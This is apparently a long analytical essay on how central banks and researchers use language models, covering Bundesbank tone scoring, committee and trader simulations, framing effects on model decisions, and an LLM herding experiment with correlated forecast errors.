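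At 84% accuracy, about 8 labels would be wrong in a text of 50 sentences. If the mistakes are as often too hawkish as too dovish, they largely cancel out, but a model that errs more in one direction will shift the score. Repeating the analysis would not reveal this bias. MILA's scores from different runs correlate at about 0.98, whereas scoring a whole document in one step gave correlations as low as 0.6. Splitting up the task makes the results more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

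The Bundesbank also compared MILA's scores for 350 speeches by ECB board members with the economy at the time. Each extra percentage point of inflation was associated with a score 0.06 to 0.13 higher, depending on the controls. The Bundesbank takes this as a sign that policymakers respond to economic conditions. They surely do, but some of this relationship comes from MILA's design. Its prompts include the inflation outlook and define talk of rising inflation as hawkish, and the defence spending example shows that identical words can score higher when inflation is high.

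### The press conference of October 2022

In October 2022 the ECB raised its rates by 0.75 percentage points and left its guidance on future rates unchanged. Geiger and colleagues note that the yield on two-year German government bonds nevertheless fell by 0.2 percentage points, as if the news were dovish. MILA's sentiment score for the statement was extremely low, and the Bundesbank suggests that the statement's pessimism may explain the fall. If the ECB sounded worried about a recession, traders could conclude that it would soon stop raising rates.

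The case is a good reason to measure sentiment separately, because a stance score alone would not have revealed the problem. But it is weak evidence that the pessimism caused the fall in yields. Traders respond to the difference between what they hear and what they expected, while MILA measures only the text. The analysis also leaves out the ECB president's answers to journalists at the press conference, so the remark that moved the market might not be in the data. A fairer test would check how often yields fell after all the statements with very low sentiment.

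### When the model changes

According to both presentations by Geiger and colleagues, the results came from Llama 3.1 70B, while the Bundesbank was using Google's smaller Gemma 3 27B and planned to use OpenAI's GPT-5. The accuracy and consistency figures therefore describe a different model from the one staff were using. In January 2026, comparing models within MILA was still listed as future work.

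A change of model can look like a change of policy. In this invented example, two models score the same two statements:

| Statement | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| April | 0.32 | 0.20 |

If staff switch models between the two meetings, the chart shows a fall from 0.30 to 0.20, and the central bank seems to have softened its stance. Yet both models rate the April statement as more hawkish than the March one. The new model's score for March separates the two effects:

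0.20 − 0.30 = (0.20 − 0.15) + (0.15 − 0.30)

The first bracket is the change in the text, +0.05, and the second is the change in the instrument, −0.15.

Rescoring the whole archive with the new model gives a consistent series, but it revises numbers that people may already have used and can add look-ahead bias. Running both models on each new statement avoids look-ahead bias but takes time, because the ECB makes only eight scheduled rate decisions a year. Subtracting the average gap between the models isn't safe either. The gap is 0.15 in March and 0.12 in April, but it could be much larger for statements made in a crisis or when inflation is very low, so the comparison has to include texts from such periods.

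All of this requires access to the old model. The Bundesbank runs language models in its own private cloud, and it can keep copies of Llama and Gemma for as long as it likes because their weights are public. OpenAI has not released GPT-5's weights, so the Bundesbank will not be able to rerun that model once OpenAI withdraws it.

A series can also break unintentionally. According to Santos, the Brazilian index stores old labels and sends only new statements to the model, which saves money. If the provider updates the model, the same chart will then mix labels from different versions. The remedy is to record the model and prompt with every run. Formatting matters too. The program had merged some sentences because spaces were missing after full stops, and a merged sentence gets only one label. A redesign of the committee's website could therefore change the score.

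### Do different models agree?

The choice of model can determine whether a tone index comes out hawkish or dovish. Nicolas, Sicard and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bitcoin A Hedge Against Central Banking?*, had two small models label the same social media messages from investors. Mistral-Nemo classed 13.5% as hawkish and 3.0% as dovish, whereas Qwen2.5-7B classed 5.5% as hawkish and 6.6% as dovish. An index built from these labels would be clearly hawkish with the first model and slightly dovish with the second. The gap may be smaller for larger models and for official statements, which are more carefully worded than investors' posts.

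The comparison closest to MILA's situation is more reassuring. *Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight* (Ayivodji, Briand and colleagues, 2026) applied six language models to sentences from more than 50,000 Canadian newspaper articles about monetary policy. The models included Gemma 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are related to two models that MILA has used. Many pairs of models had correlations above 0.7 in their sentiment scores, and American and Chinese models agreed well with each other. The models' scores agreed much less with dictionary-based scores.

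Ayivodji and colleagues conclude that the language models pick up meaning that the dictionary misses. This is plausible, but models trained on similar text could also share mistakes. Scores can also be highly correlated but differ in their average level. If one model always scored 0.15 below another, their correlation would be 1, but switching to the lower-scoring model would produce a false fall of 0.15.

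A central bank can avoid some of these problems by training its own model. In *CB-LMs*, Gambacorta, Kwon and colleagues (2024) took BERT and RoBERTa, small models that predate ChatGPT, and trained them further on central bank speeches, policy documents and research papers. These models learn to predict words hidden in a sentence and, with labelled examples, to classify sentences, but they do not write text. Some of them were better than the leading general models of the time at classifying the policy stance of Federal Open Market Committee statements. According to the BIS's summary of *CB-LMs*, the largest general models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, could do better on long news articles and when there were few labelled examples.

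Newer general models may have overtaken the specialised ones on short statements as well. The specialised models still have an advantage for a series that has to run for decades, because they are small enough for the bank to store and they change only when the bank retrains them. But they can struggle with language unlike their training text, and central banks tend to adopt new language in a crisis.

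### Thirty simulated traders

A tone score shows a central bank how one model classifies its draft, but not how traders will react. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (Collodel, 2025) proposes simulating the traders. Collodel, an economist at the Central Bank of Malta, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the transcripts of 283 ECB press conferences from June 1998 to April 2025. For each one, the model generated 30 traders with different attitudes to risk, biases such as overconfidence, and ways of interpreting the news. It then generated each trader's forecasts of interest rates over three months, two years and ten years. The spread of the 30 forecasts is the simulated disagreement among traders.

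Collodel compared this with how widely market interest rates moved in the three days after each conference, using the Spearman correlation, which depends only on rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of conferences and d is the difference between a conference's two ranks. Suppose the simulation ranks five conferences 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 from calmest to most turbulent, and the market ranks them 3, 2, 1, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5.

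The study's actual correlation was also about 0.5 for the two-year and ten-year rates. It rose to about 0.6 after a second model had repeatedly rewritten the prompt to improve the match. Adding the three previous conferences and the market's reactions to them did not help. If both measures follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of 0.5 means that the simulation correctly identifies the more turbulent of two randomly chosen conferences about two times out of three, compared with half the time by chance. The simulation also did much better than simple measures of language complexity.

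That suggests that transcripts contain information about how volatile markets will be, but it doesn't show that the tool can choose between two drafts, the use Collodel proposes. The 283 conferences include the financial crisis and the euro area debt crisis, when officials discussed alarming events and markets were volatile anyway. A model could achieve a correlation of 0.5 by recognising turbulent periods, even if no rewording would have calmed the market. Volatility in the days before each conference would be a demanding benchmark, because turbulence tends to persist. Look-ahead bias is also possible.

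Staff also would not have the full transcript when drafting a statement, because it includes the journalists' questions and the president's answers. And the market measure reflects any news in the following three days, whether or not traders disagreed about the ECB. A more direct test would randomly assign alternative wordings to real traders and check whether the simulation predicts which wording divides them more.

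### Writing for machine readers

The Bundesbank hopes checking the tone in advance could help prevent reactions like the one in October 2022. According to Koranyi (2025), in *Bundesbank chief uses AI to check dovish-hawkish balance in speeches*, investment banks already run their own models on central bank speeches, and UBS says shifts in tone sometimes precede rate changes by several months. A central bank therefore has good reason to find out how such tools will classify a draft.

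Problems arise when staff revise the draft until it gets the score they want. In the earlier example, the statement scored 0.2 with 4 hawkish sentences out of 10 that counted. Splitting one hawkish sentence into two raises the score to 3/11, or 0.27, without adding any information. Rewriting a dovish sentence so that the model labels it neutral also raises the score. Companies have already learned to avoid words that algorithms count as negative, and a central bank with its own scoring tool could adapt its language much more precisely.

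A speech adjusted in this way may still get a different score from a trader's model, and people may find it less clear than the first draft. If Nagel's staff edit a speech with MILA's help, MILA's score for the published version also partly reflects the editing. Economists who later use that score to study how policy changed will find it hard to separate the effects of editing from changes in policy. The Bundesbank warns that machines could communicate with other machines, and that the resulting feedback could amplify market movements. Keeping the first draft and its score would at least let researchers see what the editing changed. Staff could also ask colleagues who have not seen the score what they think the speech says about interest rates.

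## Simulated rate-setting and the effect of wording

While Collodel simulated the traders who react to a central bank's decision, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2025) simulated the committee that makes it. In *FOMC In Silico*, language models play the twelve voting members of the US Federal Open Market Committee at its July 2025 meeting. Kazinnik and Sinclair suggest that central banks could use such a program to rehearse decisions and test changes to their voting rules. Their paper is a preliminary draft and does not describe a tool that the Federal Reserve uses.

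### Twelve members, with and without a debate

Each simulated member is an OpenAI GPT model with a written profile of the real member's career, policy leanings and home district. A separate step classifies the member's recent speeches as hawkish, dovish or data-dependent, and gives the latest ones the most weight. All twelve members receive a table of 20 economic indicators, the committee's June statement and a news summary. They also receive an updated Beige Book, the Federal Reserve's report on regional business conditions. Language models compiled this update from web searches.

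Each member first recommends an interest rate, with reasons and a confidence level. Kazinnik and Sinclair ran this step about 100 times. The average recommendations ranged from 4.18% for the simulated Christopher Waller to 4.62% for the simulated Alberto Musalem.

The program then nudges the members' rates towards the committee's average, to imitate the informal talks that precede a real meeting. In the first round of discussion, members present their recommendations. In the second, the Chair leads a debate on employment and inflation, and in the third, members challenge one another's arguments. They give an updated rate each time they speak. A fixed formula then produces the decision:

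final rate = 0.3 × (Chair's proposal) + 0.7 × (median of the members' rates)

The median is the middle value. Normally the Chair also proposes the median, so the final rate is simply the median.

A parallel voting model starts from the same initial recommendations but leaves out the conversation. It treats each recommendation as uncertain, and more so if the member reported low confidence. Each member receives a random private signal and combines it with the initial view by Bayes' rule:

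new view = (τ_m·m + τ_s·s) / (τ_m + τ_s)

Here m is the initial rate, s is the signal, and each τ is a precision (one divided by the variance). A member who starts at 4.40% and receives a signal of 4.50% moves to 4.45% if the two are equally precise, but only to 4.42% if the initial rate is four times as precise. The members then vote on the Chair's proposal. Kazinnik and Sinclair ran this model 10,000 times.

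The signals contain no news about the economy. They vary randomly around each member's initial rate, so on average they don't change it. The voting model therefore mostly returns the middle of the language model's first answers.

### The July 2025 meeting

The final rate averaged 4.42% with the debate and 4.38% in the voting model. The real committee sets a range, which was then 4.25–4.50%, so both results mean no change. The committee did leave the range unchanged, but a forecast of no change would also have been right. Kazinnik and Sinclair take the agreement between the two methods as support for the language model's result, but the support is weak because both methods start from the same answers.

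The paper attributes the small gap between the two results to the debate, in which the hawkish members stressed persistent inflation, but its tables suggest that the gap may come from one unstable simulated member. Eleven of the twelve members ended within about 0.02 percentage points of their average starting rate, while the simulated Michelle Bowman went from 4.22% to 4.46%. Changing her figure alone moves the median of the twelve starting rates from 4.38% to 4.42%, which is the whole gap. Her initial answers also varied more between runs than any other member's.

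In the actual vote, Bowman and Waller dissented because they wanted a quarter-point cut, and Adriana Kugler was absent (Federal Reserve, 2025). Two governors had not dissented together for more than 30 years, according to KSL's *Fed keeps rates steady despite Trump's pressure, with two governors dissenting*. The simulation included Kugler and produced no dissent in any run, with or without the debate.

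It could hardly have produced one. In the version with debate, a governor other than the Chair dissents only if

(distance from the final rate / 2.5) × (1 + uncertainty) > 0.5

At the levels of uncertainty suggested in the prompt, the governor would have to want a rate at least one percentage point away from the committee's to dissent. Real dissenters rarely ask for a gap that large. The simulated consensus came from these uncertainty levels, so it is weak evidence of how the members argued.

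The simulation also had information that the real committee lacked, because its data and news ran to 31 July, a day after the committee announced its decision. The briefing may therefore have included the result. The simulation still missed both dissents, even though Bowman's profile states that she "frequently dissents from consensus decisions to keep rates steady", as she did at that meeting.

A single meeting is limited evidence, and other researchers have simulated more. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports correct predictions for 15 of the 16 meetings in 2023 and 2024, an accuracy of 93.75%. Look-ahead bias is a concern in that study too.

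### Political pressure is new information

In a second scenario, Kazinnik and Sinclair added President Trump's public attacks on the Chair, Jerome Powell. They told the members in the prompt that Powell had lost much of his authority, that the White House wanted lower rates and that likely candidates for promotion must consider their careers. In the program, they also cut the weight of the Chair's proposal from 0.3 to 0.1 and set the proposal 0.10 points below the median. They lowered the rate preferred by Waller, the most likely successor, and made it easier for him to dissent. A third scenario added the weak jobs figures the government published on 1 August.

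| Scenario | Rate with debate | Meetings with a dissent | Rate in voting model | Meetings with a dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.42% | 0% | 4.38% | 0% |
| Political pressure | 4.38% | 88% | 4.39% | 61% |
| Pressure and weak jobs figures | 4.30% | 74% | 4.32% | 62% |

The range would have stayed the same in all three scenarios. Waller cast nearly all the dissenting votes, and the program had lowered his preferred rate and relaxed the conditions for his dissent, so the 88% largely results from the scenario's assumptions. The Chair's lower proposal had almost no effect, because 0.1 × 0.10 is 0.01 points. In the voting model, pressure raised the average rate from 4.376% to 4.386%, although Kazinnik and Sinclair describe the change as a fall of about 0.08 points.

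The real meeting took place under this kind of pressure, so the second scenario is arguably a fairer replication than the baseline. It reproduces Waller's dissent in most runs but never Bowman's.

None of these changes is a framing effect, because each gives the members new information, such as that the Chair may lose his job or that employers created 258,000 fewer jobs than first reported. This is true whether or not a central banker should respond to a political threat. When Kazinnik and Sinclair tested the jobs figures separately, they also added an instruction to "treat labor as softer", which tells the model what to conclude. The model's response is therefore partly a response to that instruction.

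### The same facts in different words

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by wording the same facts differently. *Framing Matters* (2026) points out that studies of language models often confuse framing with persuasion or with a change in the facts.

Suppose inflation was 3.0% a year ago and is 2.6% now, and the target is 2%. A staff briefing could state that inflation "has fallen to 2.6%" or that it "is still 0.6 points above target". Both are true, but the first sounds like a reason to cut rates and the second like a reason to wait. If the prompt also contains a table with last year's figure and the target, the model has the same facts either way, and a systematic difference in its recommended rate is a framing effect. Without the table, a different answer could be reasonable, because the first wording leaves out the target and the second leaves out the fall in inflation.

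Real statements often combine a choice of words with an economic judgment. In *Statement by Vice Chair for Supervision Michelle W. Bowman*, Bowman (2025) justified her dissent partly by writing that inflation, leaving aside temporary effects of tariffs, "has moved considerably closer to our target". A test of framing could reword "considerably closer", but it would have to exclude the tariff effects in both versions, because her colleagues could dispute that judgment.

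The simulation's prompts contain loaded wording. The text for the Chair's opening remarks includes the claim that economic conditions "have evolved significantly since our previous statement", regardless of the data. Kazinnik and Sinclair do not report testing a milder phrase. The effects they measure range from about 0.04 to 0.12 points, and a modest framing effect could be just as large.

### What experiments have found

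No published experiment appears to have tested whether equivalent wordings lead to different interest rate decisions or different supervisory judgments of banks. The closest evidence comes from studies of choices about money and risk.

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of its four scenarios, an organisation can protect part of a $600,000 reserve fund. One wording says the safe option preserves $200,000 for certain, and the other says the same safe option loses $400,000 for certain. The risky option saves either everything or nothing. Across the scenarios, the models chose the safe option far less often when the text described losses. The gap ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option every time with the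 gain wording and 38% of the time with the loss wording.

The gaps usually shrank when the models could read more about the options first, but they fell within the researchers' limit of 10 points in only 2 of 18 cases. GPT-4.1's gap almost disappeared except in a disease outbreak scenario, which closely resembles a famous textbook problem. However, most of the extra information counted against the gamble, so it may have pushed the models towards the safe option without making them less sensitive to wording.

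Newer models are also affected. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for advice on 240 decisions in finance, health, education and law. In one decision, a user is thinking of putting $8,000 of savings into a friend's startup, with either "a 60% chance" that it will turn out well or "a 40% chance" that it will not. The wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases overall, 33.4% for GPT-5 (2025) and 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026). Direct switches between yes and no were rare (0.63%), and nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain". Such changes would still matter to a supervisor who uses the answer to decide which banks to examine.

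That seems to conflict with *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which tested 20 models and found that those trained for mathematical reasoning were largely insensitive to gain and loss wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro belongs to this group, yet it changed 32.6% of its recommendations in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The tasks probably explain the difference. Ge and colleagues offered gambles with exact payoffs, such as a 70% chance of $100, so a model could calculate which was better. The startup question gives no payoff, so a model can't calculate the answer. Interest rate decisions and judgments about a bank's management are more like the startup question.

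The effect of wording also depends on the subject of the decision. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave five model set-ups, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, choices between options with equal expected values. In a business merger, they took the safe offer 65.6% of the time when the text stressed losses and 62.4% when it stressed gains. In a sports final, they chose the boldest tactic 85.6% of the time in the loss version and 0.8% in the gain version. But the team was 15 points behind with two minutes left in the loss version and level in the gain version. A coach who is that far behind has good reason to gamble, so much of the difference may be a response to the different facts rather than the wording.

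The wording of a task can also affect a model without changing its answer. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a case study of a model called Jev, all 1,000 answers to one task favoured the safe option. Yet the loss wording lowered the model's probability for the risky option by about 11 percentage points on average, which could have changed the answer if the two options had been closer.

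The example closest to banking is in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026). Garcia-Lorite and Merino, who work at a Spanish bank and an insurer, asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to classify a borrower who earns €60,000 a year and pays €24,000 on debts. The rules in the prompt defined this 40% ratio as medium risk, but the model sometimes answered "high", depending on the wording of the request. The prompts also asked for different kinds of answer, so the result shows sensitivity to instructions more than framing in the strict sense. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026.

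### A test an institution can run

A central bank or supervisor can measure the effect of wording in its own work. Staff write two versions of a prompt that differ only in wording, and a colleague who doesn't know the purpose of the test checks that both contain the same facts. Staff then run each version many times with the same model, settings and data, starting a new conversation each time. Finally, they check whether the results differ more between the two versions than between runs of the same version.

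In an invented example, staff run each of the two inflation wordings 50 times. The recommended rate averages 4.38% with "has fallen to 2.6%" and 4.46% with "is still 0.6 points above target". The standard deviation between runs is 0.10 points for both. The standard error of the difference is

SE = √(0.10²/50 + 0.10²/50) = 0.02

The difference of 0.08 points is therefore four standard errors. If wording had no effect, a difference this large would occur less than once in 10,000 tests. Someone who ran each version only once could easily miss the effect, because the first wording would give the higher rate in nearly three out of ten comparisons.

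With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so staff should decide in advance how large a difference matters. Chandramouli and Gernand set their 10-point limit in advance. They called a model swayed if the gap reached the limit and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero, and they accepted the gap as small only if the whole interval lay within the limit. If the limit for the interest rate is 0.05 points, the model in the example counts as swayed, since its interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.12. With 50 runs per version, the measured difference would have to be about 0.01 or less to be accepted as small. With 200 runs it could be up to 0.03, because the interval is half as wide.

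An institution needs to test several pairs of sentences, because running one pair more times does not make it representative. Chandramouli and Gernand found that rewording their scenarios without changing the frame altered some of the gaps they measured by up to 50 points. If five pairs produced shifts of 0.08, 0.02, −0.01, 0.05 and 0.06 points, the average would be 0.04 with a standard error of about 0.016. That average is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is weak evidence with only five pairs, even though the first pair alone looked conclusive.

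At zero temperature, repeated runs hardly differ, so almost any shift will look large next to the variation between them. A better comparison is the variation caused by harmless edits, such as changing the order of two tables.

Staff can compare how often each verdict, such as "low", "medium" or "high", appears under different wordings. Garcia-Lorite and Merino use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the verdicts' shares. If one wording gives 80% medium and 20% high, and the other 60% and 40%, the distance is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2, so at least a fifth of the verdicts would have to change to turn one result into the other.

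### How well the remedies work

A fixed prompt template makes results comparable from one meeting to the next. It also prevents staff from trying different wordings until the model gives the answer they want. But if the template's wording biases the model towards higher rates, it will bias every result. A template also cannot control the wording of documents that staff paste into it, such as a bank's own account of its finances.

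The best-supported version of this remedy presents the facts from both sides. When Zhang and colleagues stated both the chance of success and the chance of failure in every prompt, the share of recommendations that changed with the wording fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. Repeated runs of the same prompt produced different recommendations about as often, at 7.1%. Telling the model to ignore the wording only reduced the share to 22.8%. A briefing on inflation could always give the current rate, last year's rate and the distance from the target in one standard sentence. Presenting both sides is harder in an inspection report, because a paragraph about weak management has no exact opposite.

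Running two opposed wordings is better at detecting the effect of wording than at correcting it. If the model recommends the same action both times, staff can be more confident that the wording did not determine the recommendation. If the answers differ, a person has to look at the case. At the rates found by Zhang and colleagues, that could happen in a third of cases, so the check would save little time on close questions.

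Averaging the two answers gives the right result only if the two wordings shift the model's answer equally far in opposite directions. In the inflation example, the average is 4.42%, which would be 0.04 percentage points too high if a neutral wording gave 4.38%. Averages can also hide how unreliable the individual answers are. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on legal, medical and financial cases, wording the questions in many different ways, such as "Is this a consumer question?" and "This is not a consumer question, correct?" The models answered 52–61% of the yes-or-no questions correctly on average, but no model answered every version correctly for any case.

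Asking for evidence before a verdict makes sense because a verdict written first cannot depend on reasons written later. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked for the classification first, the model sometimes wrote "high risk", calculated the ratio in its explanation and then corrected itself to "medium". A program that recorded only the first line would have stored the wrong classification. The initial prompt in *FOMC In Silico* has the same weakness, since its answer format puts the recommended rate before the reasoning.

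However, putting the evidence first does not guarantee a better answer. Garcia-Lorite and Merino found that telling the model to review the ratio before giving only a category did not help. Payne found little relation between how often models calculated expected values and how strongly the framing affected them. A supervisor should therefore ask for quotations and figures that a colleague can check, but also test whether the verdict changes with the wording.

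### Human committees are swayed too

A defender of these tools can reply that wording also influences people. Psychologists have documented this since the early 1980s, and central bankers are not known to be immune. In a smaller experiment with 198 students, Chandramouli and Gernand found a gap of 19 points among decisions made with little extra information, although the students always saw the gain scenarios first, which may explain part of it. If the alternative to a model is a committee that is also fallible, a framing effect alone is no reason to reject the model.

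But models may be more sensitive to wording than people are. Ge and colleagues gave 360 people the same choices as their models and found that gain and loss wording influenced the people considerably less than it influenced the conversational models. The reasoning models were about as consistent as people or more so, at least on gambles with exact payoffs.

A real committee has some protection against loaded wording because its members bring their own research and conversations as well as a shared staff briefing. One of them can object that the briefing makes inflation sound worse than it is. Kazinnik and Sinclair's twelve simulated members have different profiles, but they run on the same family of models and read the same packet. A loaded phrase in the packet can push all twelve in the same direction, and debate among them may not correct it.

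One advantage of the model is that staff can repeat its simulated meeting a hundred times with different briefings and measure how the wording affects the result. But someone can also keep the version that supports a preferred decision and delete the rest. An institution that uses such a model should therefore keep every prompt its staff tried, along with the answers, so that a reviewer can check whether the recommendation changed with the wording.

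## Shared models and herding: the Federal Reserve's trading experiment

Like the twelve simulated committee members, real institutions that rely on similar models can all be wrong at the same time. Suppose two funds sell the same bond on the same morning. If the second sells because it saw the first selling, it is herding, which means following others instead of its own information. If both sell because the same language model misread the same report, they have made a correlated error, which can happen even if neither knows what the other is doing.

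Herding and correlated error can both look like a wave of selling from outside, but they need different remedies. Publishing trades with a delay would make herding harder, but it wouldn't help two funds that misread a report in the same way. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) make this distinction and also separate herding from collusion, in which traders deliberately coordinate. Both are economists at the Federal Reserve, but the views in the paper are their own. They had language models play a classic laboratory game to test whether the models herd, and left correlated error to other researchers. The results below come from the revised paper, Hansen and Lee (2026).

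### A market with one asset

The game is based on a theory from 1998. In 2009, the economists Cipriani and Guarino published an experiment in which 32 finance professionals in London played a version of it. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and nobody learns which until the end. In each of eight rounds, eight traders state whether they would buy, sell or do nothing after a white signal and after a blue one. White suggests that the asset is worth 100 and blue that it is worth 0, and each signal is right 70% of the time. A computer then picks one trader, draws that trader's signal and carries out the matching decision. The others see the trade but not the signal. A program called the market maker updates the price after each trade.

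In the first version of the game, the market maker knows that every trader has a signal. The price starts at 50, rises to 70 after one buy and to 84.5 after a second. A trader who now receives a blue signal should value the asset at

value = 100 × 0.3q / (0.3q + 0.7(1 − q))

where q is the probability that the asset is worth 100, judging by the trades so far. With q at 0.845, the value is 70, which is below the price, so the trader should sell. Following one's own signal is the best choice at any price in this version, and herding never pays.

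In the second version, the market maker assumes there is only a 15% chance that something has happened to change the asset's value from 50. It therefore treats most trades as noise and moves the price slowly. Traders with a signal know that something has happened. After two buys the price is only 58, but a trader who works out what the earlier buyers probably knew would put q at 0.84. Even with a blue signal, the asset is worth 69 on average, which is more than the price, so the trader should buy regardless of the signal. Economists call this optimal herding, because copying others is the profitable choice.

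Hansen and Lee used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro, all from 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025. Each model played all the traders in its own four sessions, which gave about 256 decisions per version of the game. The models received instructions similar to those for the professionals and a record of their own earlier decisions.

| Decision | People, first version | Models, first version | People, second version | Models, second version |
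|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal, whichever it is | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow one signal, do nothing on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Same trade on either signal, with the majority (herding) | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Same trade on either signal, against the majority or with no majority | 14% | 9% | 6% | 0% |
| Never trade | 12% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Do the opposite of the signal | 3% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

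The models never herded in either version. The people herded in about one decision in twenty. Hansen and Lee estimated this share by simulation because the 2009 results do not separate herding precisely from other uniform trading. The averages also do not show how widely the models differed. In the first version, Llama 3 followed its signals in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.5 in 37%.

### Why the models did not herd

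Hansen and Lee call following the signal "rational", but in the second version herding would have been more profitable in 37% of the models' decisions, and the models missed every one of these opportunities. In one round, the price was 62 after four buys and one sell. Claude 3.7 would have sold on a blue signal, reasoning that the signal meant a 30% chance that the asset was worth 100, and therefore a value of 30. That calculation leaves out the earlier trades. Including them gives a value of 83.

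This was the usual mistake. Hansen and Lee had Claude 3.7 classify the models' explanations. In about 63% of them, the model calculated the value from the signal alone, and in the second version, the model considered the earlier trades in fewer than 10%. Written explanations may not reflect how a model reached its decision, but these fit the decisions well. They also explain the trades against the majority in the first version, because a model that ignores earlier trades will sell on either signal once the price passes 70.

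The models avoided herding largely because they failed to learn from other traders. The result is therefore a poor guide to newer models, which are better at this kind of calculation and might herd whenever it is profitable. The instructions also named the London laboratory that ran the original experiment, so the models could have recognised the experiment from their training. But a model that remembered the theory would have herded when the theory predicts herding, so recall probably does not explain the results.

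### When the models did herd

In one variant, whenever Hansen and Lee's program calculated that herding was optimal, they added a note to the prompt telling the model to follow the herd. The models then herded in 47% of decisions in the second version. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 did so in 75% and Nova Pro never did. The variant mostly measures whether models follow advice, and no real trading firm has a program that can calculate when the herd is right. But firms will try to tune their models for profit, and the variant gives some idea of what could happen if they succeed.

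To see the effect on prices, Hansen and Lee simulated 1,000 markets of 100 rounds each, using the decision patterns from the experiment. With the models that had received the advice, the final price was within 0.13 of the asset's true value in at least three quarters of the markets. In the worst market, a few misleading early signals set off a herd in the wrong direction, and the final price was off by 99.99 on a scale of 0 to 100. A supervisor who looked only at the typical market would conclude that herding had made prices more accurate.

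The second variant changed only the colours. When green meant good news and red meant bad news, the models behaved as before. When Hansen and Lee reversed the colours, the models followed their signals in 51% of decisions in the second version, did the opposite in 25% and herded in 9%. The professionals herded less, but nobody tested people with reversed colours. All the herding came from Llama 3, while Claude 3.5 did the opposite of its signal in every decision. Claude 3.7 behaved much the same with either set of colours, so newer models may have less trouble with the reversal. Share price displays in mainland China use the reversed colours, with red for gains and green for losses.

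Other changes made little difference. Hansen and Lee varied the temperature, raised the pay to a million pounds per unit of profit and extended the game to 20 rounds, and the models herded in at most 0.4% of decisions.

### Eight buyers and one signal

Claude 3.5's failure with the colours is a correlated error, because all its traders made the same mistake without copying one another. The ordinary game produced a milder case. In one round of the first version, when the price was 30, all the Claude 3.5 traders chose to do nothing if they received a blue signal. They should have sold, because the asset was worth about 16. Eight professionals might have made different mistakes, some of which would have cancelled out.

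The game also leaves out the most likely source of correlated error, because the computer draws a separate signal for each trader. Suppose instead that eight investors ask the same language model to interpret the same company report, and the model is right 70% of the time. It classifies the report as good news, so all eight have a white signal. In the first version of the game, they buy one after another, and the price climbs to 99.9 because the market maker counts eight pieces of evidence when there is only one. The asset is still worth 70 on average, with a 30% chance of being worth nothing.

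Every investor in this example follows their own signal, so the table above would show 100% rational decisions and no herding. Hansen and Lee acknowledge this problem, writing that AI could make investors' reactions more varied if it leads them to rely on private information, but that markets could become more correlated if investors also use AI to interpret the information. Institutions already use language models mainly for interpretation, to read and summarise.

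### The average of twenty forecasts

Central banks often average several forecasts in the hope that individual errors will cancel out. How far they do depends on the correlation between the errors. Let s² be the variance of one forecaster's error, n the number of forecasters and r the correlation between any two errors. The variance of the average's error combines n variances of s² with n(n − 1) covariances of r·s², all divided by n², which simplifies to

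variance of the average = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The second term shrinks as more forecasters join. The first does not, so no number of forecasters can reduce the variance below r·s².

If 20 forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the error of their average forecast has 0.6 + 0.4/20 = 62% of the variance of a single forecaster's error. If the errors were independent, it would have 5%. Averaging the 20 correlated forecasts reduces the variance about as much as averaging 1.6 independent ones, and adding another 20 forecasters would lower it only from 62% to 61%. The table shows the result when each forecaster's typical error is 0.5 percentage points.

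| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the average, as a share of one forecaster's | 5% | 62% |
| Typical error of the average | 0.11 points | 0.39 points |
| Typical spread between the forecasts | 0.50 points | 0.32 points |

The last row should worry a central bank that treats agreement among forecasters as a sign of certainty. When the errors are correlated, the forecasts lie closer together even though their average is much less accurate. If private forecasters all began using the same model to read business surveys, their forecasts would probably converge, and a chart of their disagreement would suggest that uncertainty had fallen.

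### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

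This 60% is a rate of agreement, so it cannot replace the correlation of 0.6 in the variance formula. A third test, by Kim and colleagues, measured something closer to that correlation. They had 20 models rate how well job applicants' CVs matched job descriptions, and compared the ratings with a person's. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure probably overstates how correlated the models' errors are, because an odd rating by the person shows up as an error in every model.

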